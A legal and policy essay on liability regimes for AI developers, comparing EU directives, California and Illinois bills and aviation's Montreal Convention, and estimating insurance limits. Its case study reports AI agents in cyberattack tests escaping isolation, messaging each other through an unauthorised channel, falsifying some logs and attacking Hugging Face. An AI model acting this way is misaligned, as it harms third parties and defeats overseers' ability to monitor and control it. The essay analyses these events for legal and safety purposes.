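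The proposal relied mainly on a rebuttable presumption of causation. Suppose a hospital fails to monitor a program as the law requires, the program recommends the wrong dose, and a patient's kidneys fail. The patient would have had to prove that the hospital broke its duty, that the breach probably influenced the recommendation, and that the recommendation caused the injury. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the wrong recommendation, unless the hospital proved otherwise. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered this link excessively difficult to prove.

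Under the Montreal Convention, an injured passenger has to prove that the accident caused the injury but does not have to prove fault. The patient, by contrast, would have had to prove fault and would have had help proving only one part of causation, the step from the company's lapse to the system's output. The victims of a cyberattack would still have had to show that the attack would have failed without the model's help.

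The Commission put off strict liability and compulsory insurance until a review planned for five years after the directive took effect in national law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year, so the review never took place. Axel Voss, the German member who had led Parliament's work on both the 2020 resolution and the new proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. In July 2025 the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini, in a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommended returning to strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator liable to victims.

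### Product liability for software

The EU did adopt a second reform, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether the software runs on the buyer's machine or the supplier's servers, so it covers AI systems. Because frontier developers release new models every few months, most of the AI in use will probably soon come under the directive.

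Any person who suffers covered harm can claim, with or without a contract. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage, and a link between them, but not negligence. The directive then eases that proof with several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut:

- A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction.
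- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it presumes the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely.

For example, if an insulin pump's software suddenly delivers a fatal dose, the family can rely on the obvious malfunction without having an engineer find the error in the code. A claimant who blames a large AI model for a less obvious failure would depend on the last presumption, which still requires some evidence that the system was probably defective.

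The directive has neither a threshold nor a cap. The 1985 law let member states cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical items at no less than €70 million, and the new one removes that option. Once a court finds a defect, a developer owes the whole loss, even if it took reasonable care. It can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the equivalent defence to mean the best knowledge accessible anywhere, not the usual practice of the industry. Frontier developers may often rely on this defence, because nobody can fully inspect a large model. Member states may disallow it for certain types of product.

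The directive covers some harms that a copy of the Montreal Convention would miss, including medically recognised psychological damage and the loss of personal data, so someone whose AI assistant deleted their family photographs could claim. It excludes purely financial losses, which leaves out most victims of fraud. It also treats information as distinct from a product. If a chatbot's false medical advice harms a user, courts will have to decide whether the harm came from information, as the developer may argue, or from defective software, as the user will argue.

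### How California removed the legal shield from SB 813

American lawmakers have spent more effort on how far safety compliance should protect a company, the question the PS752 case raised. Successive versions of California's SB 813 took several approaches to it in eighteen months.

The first version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone, certification would have been an affirmative defence, meaning that the developer could defeat the claim by proving the system was certified. The only exception was intentional misconduct, so a claimant with written proof that the developer had ignored warnings about a dangerous fault could still have lost. The committee's analysts warned that immunity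 from liability discourages care, and noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

By May 2025 the defence had been narrowed to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This was the reverse of presumed fault, since the court would have started by assuming the company had been careful. On paper the change was small, because plaintiffs in California already have to prove negligence, but a jury might have treated the certificate as conclusive.

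The bill stalled that year. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a new version would offer a different type of legal protection. The draft of January 2026 contained no protection from liability in its main provisions, though the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) still repeated an old cost estimate that assumed a presumption. The trade group TechNet, which opposed the bill, complained that it now "lacks clear incentives". TechNet had a point, because a company that pays for a voluntary audit would reasonably want something in return. The June draft set up a commission to write safety standards and gave audited developers no defence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

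Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*. It is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office. The state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to decide how it will designate the expert auditors, which the law calls "independent verification organizations". Under the liability clause, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A company is not liable merely for missing one of the standards.

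Neither the defence nor the presumption survived, and an audit is only evidence. This is close to the Canadian rule in *Ryan v. Victoria*, under which following the rules counts in a company's favour but does not settle whether it was careful. The clause covers any audit that was performed, whether or not the developer passed, so a victim's lawyer could use a critical report as readily as the developer could use a favourable one. The clause will probably have little effect in court before 2028, because no standards exist yet for auditors to apply.

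### Other American bills

Illinois considered a much stronger shield in the General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced in February. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. According to Quartz (2026), critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least US$1 billion, and a criminal's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill covers models that cost more than US$100 million in computing power to train.

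This would bring back the Warsaw Convention's rule with the cap set at zero. Suppose a model's failure kills 99 people, each with a provable loss of US$2 million. Ordinary law applies, and a negligent developer could owe US$198 million. If a 100th person dies, the developer owes nothing unless it was reckless. Under the Montreal Convention, by contrast, a negligent airline's liability grows with every victim and every dollar of loss.

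OpenAI supported the bill. In a statement that Quartz quoted, the company said that approaches like it focus on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems. Publishing a protocol may well help reduce that risk, but it shows little about how well the company follows the protocol. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and contrasted it with Illinois's record of regulating AI. On 22 May 2026 the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's status record for *SB3444*. A competing bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

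In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. The senators' announcement, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, compares an AI system to a defective toy car. According to PolicySoup's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, the bill includes strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products and was still in committee in mid-2026. PolicyRisk adds that a breach of a safety law would count as a defect and that courts could infer a defect from some incidents. A jury could draw that inference but would not have to, and the claimant would keep the burden of proof. By contrast, under Montreal's upper tier, a jury with no evidence either way about fault must find against the airline.

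Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the opposite in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish technical documentation and have not been reckless. Neither federal bill has become law.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, came closer to the position of people on the ground in a plane crash. It would have made developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model did something that would count as negligence or another legal wrong in a human and neither the user nor an intermediary had intended or could have foreseen it. This would address the problem of software that replaces a careful pilot, because a court would compare the system's conduct with a person's instead of asking whether anyone at the company was careless. But the comparison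 works only for tasks that people also do. The legislature did not pass the bill in its 2025 session.

### Funds, and the model nobody borrowed

Some academics doubt that lawsuits can deal with AI harm at all. Most legal systems require harm to be foreseeable, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) argue in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* that some machine-learning systems behave in ways no one could have foreseen, so courts may reject claims or decide them unpredictably. They think extending strict liability to such cases would punish developers unduly and discourage innovation. They propose "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the financial system's safety nets and funded at least partly by the AI industry, which would pay victims quickly when a lawsuit was hopeless or too expensive.

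A fund of this kind would help victims who have no one to sue under the Montreal rule because the harm came from an anonymous user running an open-weight model. But if every developer pays the same levy whatever its safety record, a careless one saves money at the others' expense. The levy would have to vary with risk, and to set it the fund would need the same information about each company's care that insurers and courts struggle to get. The European Parliament rejected an EU-wide scheme paid for with public money, but suggested that member states set up temporary funds when an event harmed so many people that the caps left most of their losses unpaid.

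Tran does not include aviation among the regimes compared, and the paper's classification of risks suggests why. Tran groups risks by complexity and by how long a response takes, and finds private insurance most workable where victims are easy to identify and losses easy to measure. Plane crashes fit that description, but Tran is more concerned with harm that spreads across borders and overwhelms any single state. Tran identifies strict liability, collective funds, channelling and shared risk as useful principles, but deliberately does not propose an institution because of rivalry between governments, which Tran considers too great an obstacle.

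No known published proposal applies the Montreal Convention's two tiers to AI developers, and the work on pilotless aircraft concerns what airlines owe their passengers. People in the AI industry who cite aviation as a model usually mean its regulator. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing before release. His essay, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, is about preventing accidents rather than who pays for them. The European Parliament's draft is still the closest to the Convention's model, because it combined strict liability, presumed fault and compulsory insurance.

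### Could companies accept the rule voluntarily?

Airlines adopted the two tiers by contract several years before any treaty required them. AI companies currently use contracts to limit their liability instead. OpenAI's standard consumer terms in the United States, for example, have limited its total liability to the greater of US$100 or what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The Montreal Convention would void such a clause in an airline ticket.

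Technology companies have nevertheless taken on liability when it helped them sell something. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the carmaker would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to cover business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of AI models. These promises cover risks that worry customers. A company choosing a chatbot may ask who will pay if it copies a novel, but has less reason to ask who will compensate a stranger defrauded with the help of someone else's chatbot.

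A promise to strangers also raises a legal problem, because a contract normally requires someone to accept an offer. In the English case *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a manufacturer advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Louisa Carlill used it, fell ill and won her case, because following the directions counted as accepting the offer. If an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, the patients have done nothing in response to the developer's promise and may never have heard of it.

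Congress found a way round this for the American nuclear industry in 1966. It let the regulator require power companies to give up certain defences, including the argument that they were not at fault, in their insurance policies and their indemnity agreements with the government. After a sufficiently serious accident, people living near the plant could enforce those waivers in court although they had signed nothing. AI developers could do something similar by writing the two-tier rule into their insurance policies or their contracts with large customers, and stating that injured strangers may enforce it. The wording would have to be explicit, because the passengers in *Evans* lost when the court found that Air Canada had not clearly given up its defence in its tariff.

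The larger obstacle is that developers have little motive to accept strict liability. A developer that did so alone would pay higher premiums than its competitors and gain few customers in return. The airlines accepted it together, under an antitrust immunity that AI developers would probably need too. The American government also pressed them to accept by making the 1966 terms a condition of flying to the United States. A government could likewise refuse to buy or license AI models from developers that had not accepted the two-tier rule. But if it applied that condition to every company selling in its market, acceptance would hardly be voluntary.

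## What would an AI developer have to show to escape the upper tier?

After the loss of PS752, Ukraine International Airlines (UIA) relied on approved manuals, an audit certificate and the fact that other airlines were still flying. A frontier developer in the upper tier would offer the same kinds of evidence. It would have to convince the court that its negligence had not caused the harm, or that a third party was solely at fault.

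### What a developer could put before a court

The developer would probably start with its own safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This document lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for, the results that would make it act, and the precautions it would then take. Developers also publish a system card with each major model, which gives test results and describes safeguards. But the defendant writes both documents. It chooses the level of care its framework sets, and the system card only records what it did.

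California has given these documents some legal force. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the state's law on frontier models requires developers to publish a framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It also makes large developers follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to US$1 million for a breach. But it sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a company that promises little can still comply fully.

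Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an independent audit every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits cover developers with annual revenue above US$500 million. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the developer or a fee that depends on the result, and it can see unredacted documents. It reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

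The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way yet to check whether a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois audit checks this, but the auditor does not have to say whether the framework is good enough. The audits start only in 2028, so a developer sued in 2026 would have none to show.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to setting a level of care. Independent experts finished writing it for the European Commission in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it as a way to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. They also agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, to act if a model exceeds it, and normally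 to bring in outside evaluators. But each company decides what counts as acceptable, and the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Reports by outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, are valuable because someone other than the defendant has examined what a model did. But no law makes a company act on the findings, and the reports don't set a standard of care.

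| Evidence | Who writes it | Does it bind the developer? | Does it set a level of care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | In California now, and in Illinois from 2028 | Yes, but the developer chooses it |
| System card | The developer | Developers must publish much of its content | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts | Voluntary, though the AI Act behind it is binding | Partly, since developers define acceptable risk |
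| California's SB 53 | State legislature | Yes | No, apart from the developer's own framework |
| Illinois audit | An outside auditor | Yes, from 2028 | No, it checks compliance with the law and the framework |
| Outside evaluation | Groups such as METR | Usually voluntary | No |

### What the PS752 rulings would make of it

The Ontario courts held that UIA's manuals did not settle whether it had been careful, partly because the manuals gave no method for judging missile threats. AI frameworks have a similar gap because they mostly deal with disasters. The Illinois Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than US$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer could fully comply with a framework built on that definition without considering a fraud that takes a family's savings. If the framework covers the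 harm, following it is better evidence of care, but ignoring it is stronger evidence of a lack of care. This hurt UIA when the judge compared its conduct with its own memorandum on high-risk flights.

Compliance with national law would not be conclusive either. Under *Ryan v. Victoria*, it counts for more when the law specifies exactly what to do, as a rule on how often to inspect an engine part does. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach, so compliance mainly proves that the developer has one and published it. These laws may be more useful to victims than to developers. For example, the Illinois Act makes a developer explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, and a victim's lawyer could ask why it left out the most relevant of them.

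A developer might also argue that its competitors did the same thing. This argument failed for UIA because the airline had no evidence that the other airlines had assessed the danger. The Court of Appeal for Ontario also cited a Canadian government investigation, which found that the last four aircraft to leave before PS752 had been at "significant risk" of misidentification. Competitors can share a bad practice and be lucky for a while, so a developer would have to show why they thought the practice was safe. This would be easier than it was for UIA, because AI companies publish some of their reasoning in system cards, but they seldom use them to explain how they secure their internal test systems.

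Finally, a court has to judge the decision on the information available when the company made it. This protects a developer from blame for a danger nobody could have discovered, but not if the developer didn't look. UIA's security director treated the lack of warnings from Iran, Ukraine and the pilot as a reason to fly, and the Court of Appeal said that missing information made his assessment worse. In the same way, a developer that never tested a model for a dangerous ability could not rely on the absence of bad results.

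### Which text could play the part of ICAO's guidance?

The Ontario courts measured UIA against Doc 10084, ICAO's advice on flying near conflict zones, because it was the closest guidance to UIA's situation. The trial judge accepted that ICAO had written it mainly for aircraft at cruising altitude. A court hearing a case against an AI developer would not need guidance that fits the case perfectly either.

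The EU code is the strongest candidate. The experts who wrote it were independent of the developers, and it covers both deliberate misuse and models that escape control, much as Doc 10084 covers deliberate attacks and accidents. A company that has signed it could hardly call it irrelevant. A court could also apply it to a company that refused to sign, since the force of Doc 10084 did not depend on anyone's signature. But Doc 10084 gave airlines a short list of warning signs for one decision, whether to fly. The code mostly calls for risk analysis and leaves much of the method to developers, so two experts could easily disagree about whether a company had followed it.

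The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 is probably too general to decide a case, because it applies to a bank's credit-scoring program as much as to a frontier model. If the harm came from poor security in a company's own systems, ordinary cybersecurity guidance would be more useful. NIST's catalogue of security controls, for example, gives detailed advice on who should have access to a system and how to monitor it.

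None of these texts deals specifically with tests of AI agents that can attack computers. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the security firm's experts thought OpenAI's account of its July incident left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. A developer could argue that it broke no accepted standard because none existed. That argument would help in an ordinary negligence case, where the victim has to prove what a careful company would have done. Under presumed fault, the developer would have to prove it, and would need an expert witness to do so.

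Good witnesses may be scarce. UIA's expert failed because he had left the industry before Doc 10084 existed. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date much faster than aviation knowledge, and many of the people who have it work for the few companies that build the models. Victims would struggle to find independent experts, but a developer relying only on its own staff as witnesses might struggle more, because it would lose if the judge did not believe them.

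### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards deliberately switched off. AI agents running on the models escaped the isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent, and the Montreal rule does not apply to the incident. But OpenAI has published a long technical report, and outside researchers have published another, so the case can serve as a test. Suppose a statute copied Article 21(2) and covered Hugging Face's cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

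OpenAI could reasonably begin by arguing that measuring a model's dangerous abilities before release is a safety precaution, and that a test with every safeguard switched on would have understated them. The test environment had no direct internet access, and OpenAI says the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. OpenAI stopped the tests after its systems raised an alarm on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the intrusion publicly on 21 July. That conduct deserves credit, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI was careful before the intrusion.

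The weeks before the intrusion are harder to defend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Its technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unofficial channel for messages between agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders in charge of incidents still did not understand the channel's significance in early July |
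| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to a cyberattack test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken control of a shared service | Took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed cyberattack tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, and linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July |

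The decision to resume testing on 7 July would probably matter most. OpenAI knew that agents under test had seized part of its systems, and it restarted tests of the same kind two days after finding out. Its best defence is that it had fixed the known weaknesses and that the agents later used an unknown one. A careful company might have thought the repairs were enough, but to prove this, OpenAI would have to show what assessment it made before restarting, who approved it, and why they thought another escape was unlikely. UIA lost largely because its assessment was missing or incomplete on each of these points.

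OpenAI could not easily argue that more care would have made no difference. The outside researchers found that the intrusion began with test runs launched from 7 July onwards, so a longer pause would have prevented it, at least that week. If it is unclear whether a proper review would have led to a pause, that uncertainty counts against OpenAI, just as uncertainty about what the pilot would have done counted against UIA.

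As at UIA, important information did not reach the people who needed it. Some OpenAI staff had seen the agents' unauthorised messages, but the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood how important the messages were. OpenAI says it is now adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident plan. This suggests that the old plan, like UIA's manuals, was too general for the danger.

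OpenAI could call the intrusion unforeseeable, since it describes the episode as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The Court of Appeal treated foreseeability as an easy test for claimants to meet, and pointed to earlier cases of missiles bringing down airliners by mistake. OpenAI had no such precedent from other companies, but it did have one in its own agents' conduct since May. Any developer that runs a similar test now has the Hugging Face intrusion as a warning, as airlines had MH17.

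Some of the other evidence is open to hindsight. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A court could not blame the company for lacking a tool that did not exist, but OpenAI had already used this kind of monitoring for some time, mainly on its staff's coding work. The question is whether a careful company would have extended it to cyberattack tests with the safeguards off. The case for doing so looks strong, unless OpenAI could show that it would have been very expensive or unreliable.

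The test may also have encouraged the agents to cheat. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. OpenAI would need to say whether it had checked the tasks beforehand, and what it expected a persistent model to do with one it could not solve.

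Based on the published record, OpenAI would probably fail to clear itself. But that record is largely the company's own account, which no lawyer has tested by cross-examination, and a fuller record could help or hurt its case.

### How good is the evidence from outside?

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents, relying heavily on AI tools that they say are often unreliable.

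OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the shorter period of 7 to 13 July, on which the researchers focused nearly all their work. The investigation did not cover the May incidents or OpenAI's planned repairs. A court could therefore learn from the report what the agents did, but little about whether OpenAI's managers had been careful.

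The terms also limit the report's weight. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, although the researchers say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about US$400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they worried that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing this is to their credit, but a victim's lawyer would use it in court to challenge the report.

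A developer that relies on its logs to prove care would have to show that its own models had not altered them. In about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some of the contents, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts at falsification it saw affected the logs that its monitors ultimately receive. Both statements may be true if they concern different records.

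Some of the best evidence might stay private. OpenAI says the outside experts who helped it, including the security company CrowdStrike, worked for its lawyers. Courts often protect such work from disclosure, which helps a defendant when the other side must prove negligence. Under presumed fault, OpenAI would have to choose between releasing the experts' findings and trying to prove its care without them.

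A developer's published list of improvements might be less damaging than it looks. American federal courts do not let claimants use a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. But courts can allow the evidence if the defendant says the precaution was not feasible, and a developer that has to prove it took care will struggle to avoid claiming this.

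METR has since called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would trace a model's misconduct back to its training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and thought the law should require it after serious incidents.

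An investigator with those powers would produce much better evidence of care than outsiders invited by the developer can. But American law keeps the Board's own accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, partly so that its investigators can concentrate on safety. If a legislature copied this rule for AI, it would have to let courts see the underlying facts. Otherwise, developers would have to prove their care without the most reliable account of what happened.

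### Blaming a partner

OpenAI might instead blame the maker of the flawed software, but it would owe the full loss if OpenAI itself was even 1 per cent at fault. Carelessness by Hugging Face would help OpenAI more, because a rule like Article 20 would reduce the claim in proportion.

A simpler example of the third-party defence comes from Meta, which blamed a partner's misconfiguration for an incident during one of its own tests. If a similar mistake had harmed a stranger and Meta argued that the partner was solely at fault, the court would first have to decide whether the partner was a third party at all. If the partner had set up the test on Meta's behalf, it might count as Meta's agent, and Meta would then be responsible for its negligence. A partner that sold the same service to many companies would be more like the airport security contractor that an American court held was not the airlines'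 agent.

Even if the partner was an outsider, Meta would have to prove that it had chosen a competent firm, warned it what the model could do, checked the setup and watched the test. One careless omission that contributed to the harm would defeat the defence. A misconfiguration also explains only how a model could reach something it should not have. If the model then did something nobody had asked for, the victim could point to how Meta had trained it.

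The defence would be much stronger if the partner had misled Meta. Suppose the partner promised to connect a model to a simulated hospital network, connected it to a real one by mistake, and then sent Meta false test results showing that it was simulated. The model attacks the network as instructed, and patients are harmed. If Meta had made reasonable checks, the partner could well be solely at fault. In less clear cases, Meta would pay the victims and then try to recover the money from the partner, as an airline can from a manufacturer.

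### Should compliance be enough?

A legislature could avoid many of these disputes by letting a developer rebut the presumption of fault just by proving that it followed an approved standard. California's SB 813 began with a defence of this kind but ended up treating an audit only as evidence. The Illinois law provides for civil penalties but gives private parties no right to sue under it, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so courts would have to decide how much a good audit proves in other lawsuits.

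The main argument for making compliance conclusive is that a developer could find out what it had to do before releasing a model, instead of learning it from a judge years later. Insurers could price the risk more easily, and companies would have a reason to pay for audits they might otherwise skip. Courts would also avoid long trials like the one over PS752.

People who know a disaster happened also tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who considered the question in advance thought it should, while more than half of those told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to. Telling people to ignore hindsight made little difference. A fixed standard would protect careful companies from this bias.

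The argument against this is that standards for AI lag behind the models. Illinois General Assembly documents require a developer to review its framework only once a year, and audits are also annual, while companies release new models every few months. At OpenAI, less than seven weeks passed between the team's sighting in late May and the start of the intrusion on 11 July. An auditor who finished in April would have missed both events and could have given the company a clean report.

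It also matters who writes the standard, because a company that can clear itself by following its own framework has an incentive to promise as little as possible. In the worked example of a US$1,000 million accident with a US$100 million threshold, suppose an easy audit costs 3 million and leaves the chance of an accident at 10 per cent. If passing it limits liability to the threshold, the company's expected cost is 13 million, which is the audit plus a tenth of 100 million. Meeting the legal standard of care would cost 25 million, even if the company could always prove that it had met it, so the company buys the audit and does nothing else.

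If the audit is only evidence, and courts accept it one time in five, the same choice costs 85 million. The company is then better off taking more care than the standard requires, at an expected cost of 36.65 million. The easy audit becomes the cheapest choice again if courts accept it more than about 74 per cent of the time. If judges called compliance evidence but nearly always accepted it, the result would therefore be as damaging as a conclusive rule.

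Courts in aviation cases have refused to allow an automatic defence of this kind. It would have given UIA a good chance of limiting its liability for PS752 to the threshold, even though the airline never made a safety assessment. In the case of the Hugging Face intrusion, a defence based on publishing a framework and filing the right reports could have excused OpenAI without any inquiry into why it resumed its tests.

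American law sometimes lets a regulator's approval defeat a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred state-law claims over a heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a detailed review. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such application. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a musician who had lost her arm to sue over a drug whose warning label the agency had approved, partly because the maker could have strengthened the warning on its own. No American agency puts frontier models through a review and approval process like the catheter's, and developers can improve their safeguards at any time.

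For now, treating compliance as evidence is the better rule, but its weight should vary. Compliance should count for a lot if the standard was specific and covered the danger that caused the harm, and if an outsider had recently checked that the developer met it. Suppose a standard described exactly how to isolate a cyberattack test, an auditor confirmed the arrangements in June, and agents escaped in July through a flaw nobody knew about. The developer should usually win on whether the isolation was adequate, but it would still have to explain what it did about any warnings that came after the audit.

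## Where could an AI threshold be set, and who could pay it?

A developer that proves it took due care still owes damages up to the threshold, so the size of the threshold matters most to careful companies and to the people their models harm anyway. Nobody can say in advance how many people an AI event might harm, so the threshold per person has to be low enough that insurers or developers could still pay if the number were very large.

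### Copying the aviation figure

At the October 2024 exchange rate, the aviation threshold is worth about US$202,500 per person. The table shows roughly what a developer would owe for deaths under the Montreal rule if each family lost US$2 million.

| Deaths | Developer proves care | Developer cannot prove care |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | US$81 million | US$800 million |
| 10,000 | US$2 billion | US$20 billion |
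| 1,000,000 | US$200 billion | US$2 trillion |

Airlines can buy enough insurance to cover the lower tier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, in the low billions of dollars. A US$2 billion policy would cover the lower tier for a full 400-seat aircraft 24 times over. If the airline had been careless and owed more, the policy could pay up to US$5 million per passenger.

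In the second row, the lower tier alone would use up that whole policy. The US$20 billion that a careless developer would owe is also the most Trout thinks any company could insure by combining several policies. The insurance industry could not cover the third row. He puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, meaning what they own beyond what they owe, at about US$1.1 trillion, and that money has to back every house, car and factory they insure.

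*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss as one of its six conditions for an insurable risk. A lower tier of US$202,500 a person would not put such a bound on an AI developer's total loss.

### What insurers will sell

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that ordinary business policies still cover most of the risk from AI agents, although the policies do not mention AI and insurers did not price in that risk. Insurers have started to exclude it. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, wrote optional clauses, effective from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such filings.

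A few specialist insurers sell separate AI policies, which pay at most US$50 million. If the lower tier for AI were set at the aviation figure, that would cover 246 deaths, fewer than the number of people many long-haul aircraft carry.

Even these policies may not cover the most important harm here, which is harm caused by a defect in the underlying model. Three developers supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses use, so one defect could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude such losses for now. That makes sense for insurers, but a hospital whose AI system misread scans because of a flaw in the model would have no cover, and its patients' compensation would depend on whether the developer could pay.

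Catastrophes are even harder to insure. According to Trout, existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. After talking to insurers, he expected a few of them to cover a frontier developer for up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, an insurer breaks even, before its own costs, if it pays the full sum once every ten years. Trout thought nobody would sell cover much above US$500 million.

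He nevertheless proposes that the few developers at the frontier should have to carry about US$2 billion or more each, for catastrophes only. US$2 billion is forty times the US$50 million figure. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurers to pool the risk. In a 2026 report, Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about the wider market. They think cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and many of the co-authors work for insurers or brokers.

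### The developers' own money

The premiums would be affordable. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to US$70 billion. At a premium rate of 10 per cent, US$2 billion of cover would cost about one day of that revenue.

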